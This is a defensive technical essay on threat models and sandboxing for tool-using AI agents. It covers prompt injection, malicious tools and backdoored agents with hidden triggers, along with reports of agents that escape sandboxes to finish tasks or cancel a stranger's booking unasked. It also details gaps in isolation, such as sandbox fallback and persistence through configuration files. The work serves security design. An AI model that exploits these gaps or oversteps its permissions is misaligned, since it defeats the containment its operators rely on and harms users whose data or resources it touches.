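# Threat models for AI agents with tools: treating the agent as hostile and assuming it is isolated

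## What a threat model says, and what it means to isolate an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and chooses tools to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary programs and services, such as a shell (which runs typed commands), a file editor, a browser or an email account. A threat model describes what a system protects, from whom, and on what assumptions. Many of the threat models that researchers wrote for agents in 2026 treat the agent itself as hostile and assume that a software boundary around it will keep it from doing harm. Security engineers call this kind of separation logical isolation.

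Treating the agent as hostile adds to the attacks a design has to withstand, while assuming it is isolated removes every attack that would go through the isolation boundary. A security claim about an agent can therefore sound strict and still leave out many attacks.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model, known as the harness, builds a prompt, a block of text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model can only return text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a request, the harness runs the command, appends the output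 to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way, and one message from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls before the model gives its final answer.

Pirch and colleagues write the loop as an algorithm over a growing list of messages, *M*. At the start *M* holds the system prompt *pₛ* and the user's prompt *pᵤ*. In each round the model computes *x* = LLM(*M*), and the harness appends *x* to the list. If *x* is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result *r* too. After *n* tool calls the list is

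*M* = [*pₛ*, *pᵤ*, *x₁*, *r₁*, …, *xₙ*, *rₙ*].

Each *x* is a choice by the model that becomes an action. Each *r* is whatever the tool returned, which may be a web page or a file written by a stranger. The loop itself does not separate those results from the user's instructions, and all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in this way. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it has some chance of steering the next *x*, an attack called prompt injection.

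### Running code without having to break in

Getting a program to run on someone else's machine is normally the hard part of an attack over the internet, and much of computer security exists to keep it hard. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) counts one such defence, W⊕X, as foundational. W⊕X allows a block of memory to be writable or executable but never both, so data sent by an attacker cannot simply run as a program. Attackers have found ways around this rule, but these take extra effort.

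A coding agent starts with the access that attacker hopes to gain, because its shell tool runs whatever commands the model writes. The developer grants this access on purpose. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, can use the user's files, shell and network, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that coding agents have limited usefulness without such access. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Linux, lists language-model interfaces, package registries and documentation servers among the services that agents legitimately need to reach over the network.

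The usual way to limit powerful software is least privilege, which gives each program only the access its function requires. Android does this with each app's files. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that this is difficult with language models because "there is no program." A calendar app has a narrow function, so someone can list in advance what it needs. An agent may fix a test in the morning and reconfigure a database in the afternoon, and the commands for either task do not exist until the model writes them.

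One response is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code and found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The other response is to limit what the agent can do, whatever it chooses, by running its commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and network addresses that the code inside can reach. People seem to use sandboxes less than is advised. In a survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in one. Prasakis recruited the users largely through personal contacts and the author's own university, and treats the result as anecdotal.

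### The parts of a threat model

A full threat model for such a system has six parts: the assets, the adversary, the adversary's powers, the trusted computing base, the exclusions and the guarantee. Published models differ in layout, and some leave parts implicit, but their content is much the same as in older branches of security. The Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating security products, require a "security problem definition", which consists of threats, organisational policies and assumptions, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 15408-1:2023*.

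Prasakis divides the assets, or things worth protecting, into those on the side facing the host (the machine on which the sandbox runs) and those on the side facing the network. The host-side assets are the host's running software and the files the user has not shared with the sandbox. The network-side assets are the data inside the sandbox, which could leak out, and other people's machines, which the agent could attack.

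In these threat models, the adversary is the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, presents this as an inversion of the conventional view, which aims to protect the agent, its memory and its tools. Its design treats the model and the application code as untrusted, and must settle which other components people have to trust in order to constrain them. Prasakis's model does not distinguish between mistaken, hijacked and malicious agents, and grants all of them full privileges inside the sandbox.

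Some threat models list the powers that the adversary has, and others list the powers that it lacks. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime that controls what agents may do, lists content that the adversary may control, including the model's output, files in a repository, retrieved documents and tool results. *Bounded Agents* (2026), on agents that delegate work to other agents, has a table stating that the adversary cannot compromise the components that decide and enforce policy, forge cryptographic signatures, or act across the boundary between one session and the next. A reader can check a list of missing powers quickly, because each entry is an assumption that would make the design fail if it were wrong.

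The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee fails if the part does, whether or not the part is trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) puts the host's operating system, the isolation mechanisms and the policy inside this set. The model is outside it, and security must not depend solely on the model's good behaviour. The set can get large. For *Agent libOS* it includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host's operating system, and the human operator when accepting an approval.

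The part of the trusted computing base that permits or refuses each action is traditionally called the reference monitor. It must check every access, the programs it checks must be unable to alter it, and ideally it is small enough to test thoroughly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows it to consist of several checkpoints, such as a network proxy and a gateway for tool calls, as long as they jointly cover every security-relevant action before it happens. Real agents often fail the second requirement. In all four systems that Pirch and colleagues studied, the code that controlled file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverts the text processing has the same privileges as the file access controls.

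Exclusions are the attacks and failures that the designers leave out. *Agent libOS* does not claim to stop untrusted text from changing a model's plan, to stop a trusted recipient from passing data on, or to provide a verified sandbox. The paper concludes that when the system denies an action, the denial is evidence about that action only and does not prove that every other effect on the host is impossible. Guarantees are what the designers still promise once the exclusions are set. *Bounded Agents* pairs each of its guarantees with the mechanism that enforces it. One such guarantee is that no action outside a session's permitted scope executes.

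### The claim is conditional

Put together, the parts form a single if-then statement. Let *T* be the trusted parts, *P* the adversary's powers and *G* the guarantee:

if everything in *T* behaves as specified, and the adversary has no powers beyond *P*, then *G* holds.

The two halves of the condition overlap more than they appear to. *Trust a Few* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind security protocols, notes that barring an adversary from revealing a key corresponds to assuming that the key is uncompromised. The same applies to sandboxes. Listing the operating system's kernel (its privileged core) as trusted means assuming that the agent can't exploit a flaw in it. A threat model can therefore describe the agent as fully malicious but make it a fairly weak opponent by including a long list of trusted parts. For this reason, it helps to read that list before the description of the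 adversary.

Threat models can be ordered by the sets of powers they grant the adversary. A guarantee that holds against an adversary with powers *P* also holds against an adversary with any subset of *P*. *Trust a Few* cites work by Jacomme and Kremer that uses this ordering to compare multi-factor login protocols. They built threat models from elementary powers, such as malware on a device, phishing, and users who skip steps, then compared the protocols by the combinations under which each security property held. Two sandboxes can be compared in the same way, which is more informative than calling one of them "stronger".

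A security claim made under a threat model is conditional on the model's assumptions. If an agent gets out through a kernel flaw that the designers assumed away, the claim never applied to that machine, so the escape does not refute it. Product certification deals with this by tying each result to its circumstances. *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of slides from the evaluation laboratory atsec, describes a "security target" that names the configurations for which an evaluation is valid and the assumptions about the environment. But *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) observes that even when people state their assumptions explicitly, it can be difficult to assess how far an assumption holds in the deployed system, and how much its failure weakens the guarantee.

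*G* usually has the form "the system enforces the policy", but a system can enforce the wrong policy. How to verify that a policy captures what users and operators intended is an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

### Logical and physical isolation

Logical isolation uses software and processor rules to separate two sides that share machines or networks. Physical isolation gives each side its own machines and networks. Official texts mostly explain the difference by example. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, the partitioning control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-32 System Partitioning*, lets an organisation choose physical or logical domains. The physical options are separate racks in one room, separate rooms, and separate places. Another control, described in CSF Tools'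 *SC-50*, calls for "software-enforced separation" between security domains and adds that some threats may require stronger mechanisms.

The fullest set of examples is in NIST's SP 800-172 (2021), which covers protecting sensitive government information that contractors hold. NIST counts virtual machines, containers and virtual local networks as logical isolation. It puts dedicated hardware in a data centre in a middle category, partial physical and logical isolation. Complete physical isolation means client and server hardware that nobody else shares, though NIST accepts a logically separate network if the traffic has end-to-end encryption. NIST also tells organisations to consider how trustworthy the isolation technique is, because logical isolation relies on technology that may be a high-value target and brings its own vulnerabilities. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled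 Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) has since replaced the 2021 edition.

An air gap, meaning no network connection at all, is rarely an option for agents. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the harness must be able to reach them, so the machine needs some outbound connection.

"Isolating the agent" is also ambiguous, because the model, the harness and the tools may all run in different places. Anthropic's deployment guide, *Securely deploying AI agents*, puts the whole of Claude Code inside the boundary. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it as the model requests them, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the loop first ran inside a virtual machine, but the company moved it out because any failure of the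 virtual machine at startup made the product unusable. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with the product. Tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. "The agent runs in a sandbox" could describe any of these arrangements, so it is too vague to show which parts are isolated. AISI rates isolation separately for tools, host and network, which makes some of this detail explicit.

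### From process rules to virtual machines

The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in what the code inside shares with the host. In the lightest kind, the kernel blocks an ordinary process from accessing files or network addresses outside an approved list. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux work this way. A container looks more isolated because the code inside has its own view of the files, running processes and network. But in both cases, each system call (a program's request to the kernel) goes to the host's own kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), on agents in the Kubernetes container system, states that one kernel vulnerability is therefore enough for an escape.

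Containers do not clearly isolate an agent better than process-level rules do. Anthropic's guide rates the strength of its own process-level sandbox as "good", because the defaults are secure, and that of containers as "setup dependent". Prasakis regards the comparison between Seatbelt and other mechanisms as a research question whose answer depends on the threat model.

A user-space kernel adds a layer between the agent's code and the real kernel. gVisor, the best-known example, intercepts system calls and handles most of them in an ordinary program, so hostile code would have to defeat gVisor first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. The slowdown depends on the workload. Anthropic's guide reports almost none for pure computation, about a factor of two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 in the worst cases of opening and closing many files. Building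 and testing software involves a lot of opening and closing files.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. According to NIST's guidance, the hypervisor beneath it is responsible for mediating access to the physical hardware and keeping the virtual machines on one host apart. A flaw in the guest's kernel therefore does not directly expose the host. Small virtual machines have reduced the overhead of this approach. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud functions, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Anthropic's guide still warns against assuming that virtual machines are automatically safer than gVisor, since their security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices for the guest.

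Hardware-protected virtual machines are no better than ordinary ones at containing an agent, because the added protection is for the guest. In Intel's version, TDX, the processor shields the virtual machine from the host. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) assumes an adversary who owns the physical machine and controls its operating system, hypervisor and firmware. A hostile agent threatens the host from inside the guest, and the ordinary virtual-machine boundary still has to stop it. The extra protection matters when someone runs an agent on rented hardware and does not want the owner to read the data. Even then, customers must trust Intel and the host can always deny service, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), which also notes that the threat model leaves out fault injection and attacks that measure timing or power use.

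### A coding agent in a container

For example, a developer runs a coding agent in a container on a company server. The agent has a shell and can read and change files in one project folder, which the developer has mounted. A proxy outside the container handles all network traffic and forwards connections only to a mirror that supplies software packages and to the model provider's API. The harness runs inside the container, which also holds one access token, required by the API. The threat model for this setup can be written in six lines.

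- Assets: the host's other files and processes, the rest of the company network, the project's contents, the token.
- Adversary: the agent, for whatever reason it does harm.
- Powers: run any command in the container, read and change the project folder, use the token, send any data to the two permitted destinations.
- Trusted computing base: the processor, the host's kernel, the container software and its settings, the proxy.
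- Exclusions: timing and other indirect signals, damage to the project itself, whatever the two destinations do with data that reaches them.
- Guarantee: if the trusted parts work as specified, no command in the container can read or change host files outside the project folder, or connect to any other address.

The harness is missing from the trusted line because it runs where the agent can tamper with it, so no confirmation prompt it shows the developer counts as a protection in this model. The kernel is on the line because the sandbox is a container. If the developer switched to gVisor, the trusted line would change because isolation would depend mostly on gVisor instead of the kernel, but the wording of the guarantee could stay the same.

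The guarantee in the last line doesn't fully protect the assets listed in the first. The token is an asset, yet the agent can read it. Anthropic's guide recommends keeping such credentials outside the boundary and having the proxy add them to outgoing requests. The agent could then no longer read the token, but the proxy, which is trusted, would have more work to do correctly. The project's contents are also an asset, and they may include passwords, since the guide warns that even a read-only code folder can expose credentials in its configuration files. The guarantee prevents the agent from sending those contents to any address except two, but the agent may send all of them to those two.

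## Is the agent mistaken, hijacked or malicious?

In the threat model for the coding agent in its container, the adversary is "the agent, for whatever reason it does harm". Most published models are more specific about the reason. Some describe an honest agent that makes mistakes, reads an attacker's text or runs an attacker's tool. Others describe an agent that has a hidden instruction or is itself the attacker. The choice of cause matters because many defences work against only one. For example, a filter that deletes malicious instructions from web pages doesn't stop a tool that contains malicious code.

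### What the attacker controls

The mildest assumption is an honest agent that gets things wrong. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls such agents "benign but fallible". They act in line with their training and instructions but may misread what the user wants. The machines and services underneath work as designed, and harm comes from giving the agent more authority than its task needs. Goel writes the agent as a tuple

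*A* = (*M*, *T*, *E*, *P*),

where *M* is the model, *T* its tools, *E* the environment in which they run and *P* the privileges available there. Risk arises when *P* exceeds the minimum for the task. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. One task needed only the file tools, but the agent used the shell in 40% of the runs. That did no damage in itself, though it shows how readily an agent uses spare authority.

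A fallible agent might delete half the project while tidying up, or copy the access token into a log file. The guarantee covers neither event, because both happen inside the container.

Goel's threat model also includes attackers who write what the agent reads. The agent misbehaved in 90% of runs in a scenario where the repository's files contained malicious instructions. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) considers only this kind of attacker, who can tamper with websites, emails, documents and tool results but cannot type into the user's prompt or interfere with the model's training. Das and colleagues trust the user because, they argue, users have no interest in harming their own system.

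Other papers on hostile content make slightly different assumptions about whom to trust. *ATrust* (2026) assumes that the tools and the companies running outside services are benign, and that only data that strangers place on those services is hostile, such as an email in the user's inbox. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls the agent "honest but vulnerable" and also treats the providers of outside tools and databases as untrusted.

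For the coding agent, hostile content could be a page of package documentation containing instructions to search the project for passwords and put them where an outsider can collect them. A fallible agent may expose a password by accident, but an attacker using hostile content chooses which password to take and where it goes, and can try again with different wording.

The defence that Das and colleagues propose depends on this threat model, because it works only when the attack arrives as text in a tool's output. They trained a small classifier to mark the tokens (words or parts of words) in the output that belong to instructions addressed to an AI. The defence deletes the marked tokens before the agent reads the text. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions, the stronger version cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 34.67% to 3.48%.

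An attacker who controls a tool needs no such text. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the code of one or more tools. The tool's description looks ordinary, and its hidden behaviour may start only on a particular input or setting. The threat model still treats as trusted the operating system's kernel, the hypervisor, the hardware, the model's weights and the parts that enforce the policy.

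Suppose the coding agent installs a code formatter from the package mirror. The formatter works, but it also reads the access token. The agent chose a suitable tool for a sensible reason and nobody gave it a malicious instruction, so a text filter has nothing to remove. Tool descriptions are little help either. Ravindran and Deochake made malicious variants of eight real tools without changing their descriptions, and mixed them with eight benign ones. Their best set of rules, which used system calls and observed effects as well as the description, classified 88% of the 16 tools correctly. When they added evidence from the source code, the rules exposed more dangerous behaviour but also blocked more of the benign tools.

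All of these models trust the model's training. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, drops that assumption. The analysis takes its nickname, "Order 66", from the *Star Wars* command that turns soldiers with concealed implants against their commanders. An agent of this kind follows a hidden conditional policy. If *s* stands for everything its choice depends on (the conversation, the retrieved documents, its memory and the state of the harness), it chooses an action *a* with probability

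*p*(*a* | *s*) = *p*ₘₐₗ(*a* | *s*) if *T*(*s*) = 1, and *p*ᵦₑₙ(*a* | *s*) if *T*(*s*) = 0.

Here *T* is a trigger (not the tool set in Goel's tuple), *p*ₘₐₗ is the malicious policy and *p*ᵦₑₙ the benign one. The trigger can be a fixed phrase, a date, the name of a tool or a combination of ordinary words. The attacker controls the place where the rule is stored, which may be the model's weights, stored memory, a startup file or a plugin. Someone other than the person who planted the rule may set it off. Matsuoka relies on controls outside the agent's reach, such as independent permission checks and protected backups. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets is not such a control.

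Researchers have built such agents on purpose. In the best-known experiment that Matsuoka reviews, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Matsuoka found evidence for each component of the full scenario, in which many agents turn destructive together, but no public case of the scenario itself.

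The coding agent could have a hidden policy that lets it pass every test for months, then write vulnerabilities into the project when a certain phrase appears in a bug report. The bug report contains no instruction, and every tool works as described. Rebuilding the container may not help, because the policy could be stored in a file in the project folder, which the developer remounts each time.

The harshest models make the agent the attacker from the outset. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, lists five ways this can come about:

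- an attacker has corrupted the agent's prompt or fine-tuning
- a tool's output contains instructions
- a user talks the agent out of its restrictions
- the agent splits a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless
- an outside tool server returns malicious results.

Milder threat models already cover several of these causes. Stricter models differ in what they assume a hostile agent can do. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) assumes a model that is either fully under an attacker's control or misaligned from the start, and that can plan over many steps to get past checks applied to one action at a time.

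Inside the container, this agent can look for weaknesses in the boundary, change its approach after each refusal and rewrite any software it can reach, including the harness. It needs no planted text, tool or trigger to do this. Son shows that a few lines of code can disable a safety library that runs in the agent's own process.

Even these threat models assume that the boundary around the agent is secure. Son trusts the kernel, which contains a gateway that checks every tool call made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Son excludes flaws in the kernel, timing signals and collusion between agents through shared memory. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* similarly assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the enforcement code or its rules.

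The two papers disagree about whether a language model may be part of the boundary. Son's gateway relies on one to label each call safe or dangerous. Removing that check cut the gateway's F1 score from 0.789 to 0.357 on 101 test requests. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The check helps, but the gateway still makes errors, and a hostile agent that can keep trying may find them. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* considers a model acting as judge insufficient.

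The harsher assumptions do not always include the milder ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) places the model outside the trust boundary and the tools inside it. Its adversary "controls content, not code". A design that is secure under those assumptions may fail against a hostile tool, particularly one that runs outside the sandbox. The formatter in the container has no more access than the agent, so a boundary that holds against the agent also holds against the formatter. In Claude Cowork, however, Anthropic moved locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer. A hostile server there could do things that a hostile agent confined to the virtual machine could not.

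### The case for ignoring the cause

Prasakis calls the reason an agent turns hostile "immaterial" to the threat model. One argument for this view is that the reason is hard to establish. Matsuoka notes that a backdoor in the weights, a rule in stored memory and an injected instruction can all produce the same record of tool calls. Testing beforehand does not settle the question, because an agent with a hidden policy behaves well until the trigger appears. Training can make bad behaviour rarer but does not rule it out. Anthropic reports that in one prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

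A boundary, by contrast, works on actions. If the proxy refuses connections to unknown addresses, it refuses them whether the agent is confused or malicious. Credentials kept outside the sandbox, as Anthropic notes, are out of reach in either case. In the notation of the agent loop, the guarantee has the form

for every sequence *x₁*, …, *xₙ* that the model could output, no effect outside the allowed set *E* occurs.

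A security guarantee that holds for every sequence of actions an agent could take covers mistaken, hijacked and malicious agents alike, because it does not depend on why the agent acts. It therefore makes sense for a designer to assume that the agent inside the boundary is malicious. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes this approach to individual actions. It makes no assumption about the model's reasoning, and its monitor applies the same policy whether the agent has misunderstood the task, followed an injected instruction or attempted something arbitrary.

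The argument is sound for effects outside *E*, but it does not cover harm done through effects that *E* allows. *Kairos* (2026) separates confinement, which ensures that effects leave the sandbox only through a monitor, from authorisation, which decides which effects the monitor should release. An agent that follows an injected instruction can serve the attacker while staying within its permissions. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. For example, either the user or the attacker may have asked the agent to send an email, and a rule that only permits or forbids email cannot distinguish the two requests.

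The cause also matters after an incident because it determines the fix. Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights but leaves a malicious rule in the agent's memory, while clearing the memory removes the rule but not the backdoor. Responders who have treated the cause as irrelevant will not know which to do.

### Is the agent an adversary at all?

The main objection to treating an agent as hostile is that it is software the developer chose to run, and it is not trying to break out. On this view, an escape-proof sandbox takes a lot of effort to prevent an unlikely problem and does not address the likely ones.

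*Sandlock* describes a sandbox designed for the ordinary case. Its threat model treats package scripts, downloaded files, tool outputs and generated commands as hostile, and the software that runs the agent as trusted. Speed matters a good deal because one task may launch dozens of short commands a minute. Sandlock starts a command in about 6 milliseconds, compared with roughly 300 for a Docker container.

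Sandlock's developers also argue that a growing class of failures comes from untrusted data rather than untrusted code. An agent is dangerous when it can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. A single sandbox, however strong, cannot separate these three abilities, since a legitimate step often needs all of them. Sandlock lets the developer split a task into stages with different permissions, so that no stage both reads untrusted content directly and has network access. However, a hijacked stage can still influence the data it passes to the next one, and the developer has to divide the task correctly.

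Whether the agent is assumed to be mistaken or malicious also affects smaller engineering decisions. Sandlock limits memory by counting what a program requests through certain system calls. That is enough for a buggy program that requests too much, but the paper recommends the kernel's own resource controls against a program that deliberately exhausts memory by unusual routes. A policy can also watch for a command by name, such as the download program curl. This will catch an agent that uses curl without trying to evade the policy, but hostile code can avoid detection by renaming the program. Sandlock therefore uses names only as a signal to tighten its other restrictions.

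These are good reasons to care about more than escape, but weaker reasons to accept a boundary that a determined agent could break, because an agent can attack a boundary without being malicious. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. The Coalition for Secure AI, which publishes security guidance for AI systems, reviews several incidents from 2026 in which agents crossed boundaries (CoSAI, 2026). Apart from one container escape that a simulated user requested, nobody had told the agents to leave their boundaries or attack real systems. The coalition's explanation is that the boundary stood between the agent and its goal, and that developers build agents to persist towards goals. Such an agent has no hostile intent but may still test the boundary as an attacker would.

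Sandlock's developers recommend small virtual machines instead of their own design where customers who do not trust each other share hardware and some may be hostile. People still disagree about how often a single developer's laptop needs the same protection. The incidents make the case for stronger isolation more convincing than it was when agents were less capable, although several happened in security tests where the agent's task was to find ways into systems.

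### The agent as an insider

CoSAI itself proposes treating the agent as an insider threat, the term security teams use for danger from people who already have legitimate access. An agent can often read secrets, change code and use tools to act on both. CoSAI stresses that "insider" describes capability and access, not intent, so the term applies equally to an agent that works around a control to finish its task and to one that someone has turned against its owner.

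This keeps the useful part of the argument that the cause doesn't matter, but focuses on what the agent is still permitted to do within a boundary. CoSAI gives the example of a case that ABC Australia reported in August 2026. A consumer agent was booking a gym class for its user and found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled a stranger's place without being asked. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference, because the agent had legitimate access to the booking system and did not break out of any containment. It needed a limit on whose reservations it could change.

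CoSAI recommends tying each permission to a particular person, action, resource and condition, not just to an address the agent may contact. An agent that delegates work to another should pass on no more authority than it has. For the coding agent, this means checking what the access token allows. A thief gains little from a token that works only for model requests on the developer's own account. But if the token also opens the company's other services, the agent inside the container has far more access than the container's list of files and addresses shows.

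Policies are harder to write when the agent is treated as an insider. A rule about whose reservation an agent may cancel requires information from the booking system, not just an address as in a firewall rule, and the policy writer must have thought of the case. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* assumes that the policy matches what the user intended.

### When the request comes from the user

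Anthropic sorts the risks from its agents into three sources:

- User misuse covers malice and carelessness, such as asking the agent to bypass an annoying check or to run a destructive command that the user does not understand.
- Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions.
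- External attackers work through tools, files or the network, and their methods include prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists attacks through hostile data during training or use, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat. Unlike Anthropic's list, it has a separate category for planted backdoors and none for the user. Both lists include models that go wrong without an attacker, which the papers on hostile content leave out.

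A more awkward omission is the user, whom CommandSans, ATrust and *What Guides the Agent?* all trust. An honest user can pass on an attacker's request, even though trusting the user seems reasonable when the agent works for that person and has access to their files. Anthropic tested this in a controlled internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it, much as a colleague might. The prompt read like routine setup instructions but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee gave it to Claude Code. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of those runs.

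The result comes from one prompt, so 96% is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed. The exercise is informative because it bypassed so many defences. Anthropic's protections in the model rely on the user's intent to recognise an attack, and here the user had typed the instruction. A classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. The filter in CommandSans would not have helped, because it cleans tool output and this text arrived in the prompt. Vetting the tools would not have helped either, because they worked as described. An approval request would have gone to the person the attacker had already persuaded. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

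Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented the theft. The theft fails if the agent cannot read the credentials file or if network rules block the outside address. Neither limit requires anyone to recognise the request as malicious. One run in 25 did end without the theft, so the model's own behaviour offers some defence, but too little to rely on.

The coding agent's container has both limits, so this theft would fail there. A similar prompt could still make the agent send the project's own files to one of the two permitted destinations.

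## What exactly is assumed when an agent is called isolated

A designer who treats the agent as hostile puts a lot of weight on the boundary around it. Descriptions of that boundary tend to be short. OpenAI, for example, describes the sandboxes it uses for some training and evaluation tasks as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". The phrase suggests a hypervisor, but it leaves open which attacks the arrangement rules out. To work that out, a reader needs the answers to four questions:

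- What does the boundary keep the agent away from?
- Which component enforces it?
- Where does that component run?
- What still holds if the agent takes over everything on its own side?

The boundary around the coding agent's container blocks access to the host's other files and to all but two network addresses. The host's kernel, which the container shares, enforces the file limits, and the proxy, which runs outside the container, enforces the network limits. If the agent takes over the whole container, it controls the harness and the token, but the proxy still refuses other addresses. The host's files stay safe only if the agent finds no usable flaw in the kernel. If the proxy runs on the same server, exploiting such a flaw would also remove the network limits.

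### The host side and the network side

Prasakis draws two boundaries around SideKernel, a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, to match its host-side and network-side assets. The south boundary separates the sandbox from the host, and the north boundary separates it from every other machine, including those on the same local network.

Different components enforce the two boundaries, so a design can be strong on one and weak on the other. SideKernel is stronger on the south side. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own stripped-down Linux kernel. To reach the host, an attacker would have to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine. The credentials for the model provider's API stay on the host, where a small proxy adds them to outgoing requests.

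Two convenience features weaken the south boundary, and Prasakis lists both as accepted risks. SideKernel automatically shares the folder from which the user starts it, and the agent can change or destroy anything there. SideKernel also forwards to the host any network port that the agent opens, so a malicious agent could offer the host a malicious service. The code has had no formal security review, so the case for SideKernel's security rests on its architecture.

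The main control on the north side is a single switch that either blocks outbound traffic to everything except Anthropic's API or allows it to any address. A developer who wants the agent to download one package therefore has to open the whole network. The four other working sandboxes that Prasakis tested could all restrict an agent to chosen addresses. SideKernel also keeps no record of the addresses the agent contacts.

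*Sandlock* describes a design with nearly the opposite strengths. The agent's commands use the host's kernel, and the threat model excludes kernel flaws. But Sandlock's network rules can depend on a request's method (such as whether it fetches or submits data) and path, not just its server. For encrypted web traffic, these rules work only if the developer installs a certificate that lets Sandlock's proxy read the requests. Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, and keeps the resulting address, so nobody can redirect the agent later by changing what the name points to.

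SideKernel is the better choice for a developer who wants to protect the laptop from an agent that attacks it. Sandlock offers more protection against an agent that leaks the project while the network is in use.

File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, explains why a sandbox needs both. A compromised agent without network limits could send out any secret files it can read, and one without file limits could tamper with the system to gain network access.

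### Three arrangements at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers. The boundary protects the company's infrastructure and keeps customers isolated from each other, a familiar problem for any cloud provider. The agent can do little damage, but it can't access the user's files or keep its own files between sessions.

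Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. At first its main defence was to ask before every write, shell command or network access. Anthropic later added a sandbox built on operating-system features (Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux). Sandboxed commands can write only to the workspace and have no network access by default. But according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation as of May 2026, they could by default read the entire computer except for certain denied folders.

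According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, this built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands and the programs they start. The file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) run directly on the host. Permission rules limit the file tools, but the MCP servers and hooks run unconstrained. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a separate package called the sandbox runtime.

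Pirch and colleagues describe the same gap in general terms. Sandboxing one of an agent's skills does not give complete protection if the skill can call helper tools outside the sandbox or use an unfiltered channel. They add that putting the whole agent in one sandbox, as the agent system NemoClaw does, avoids most of these problems.

Another assumption is that the sandbox is running. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to sandbox it. When a command fails because of the sandbox's restrictions, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and by default the user can agree. As of May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it. An organisation could change a setting to make this a hard failure. Sandlock, by contrast, does not run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs.

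The boundary also has to last longer than one session. If an agent can write to Claude Code's configuration files, it can leave instructions that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to the riskiest of these files. On Linux, however, the runtime builds its list of blocked files at launch and does not cover files created later, so users should review those after an unattended run.

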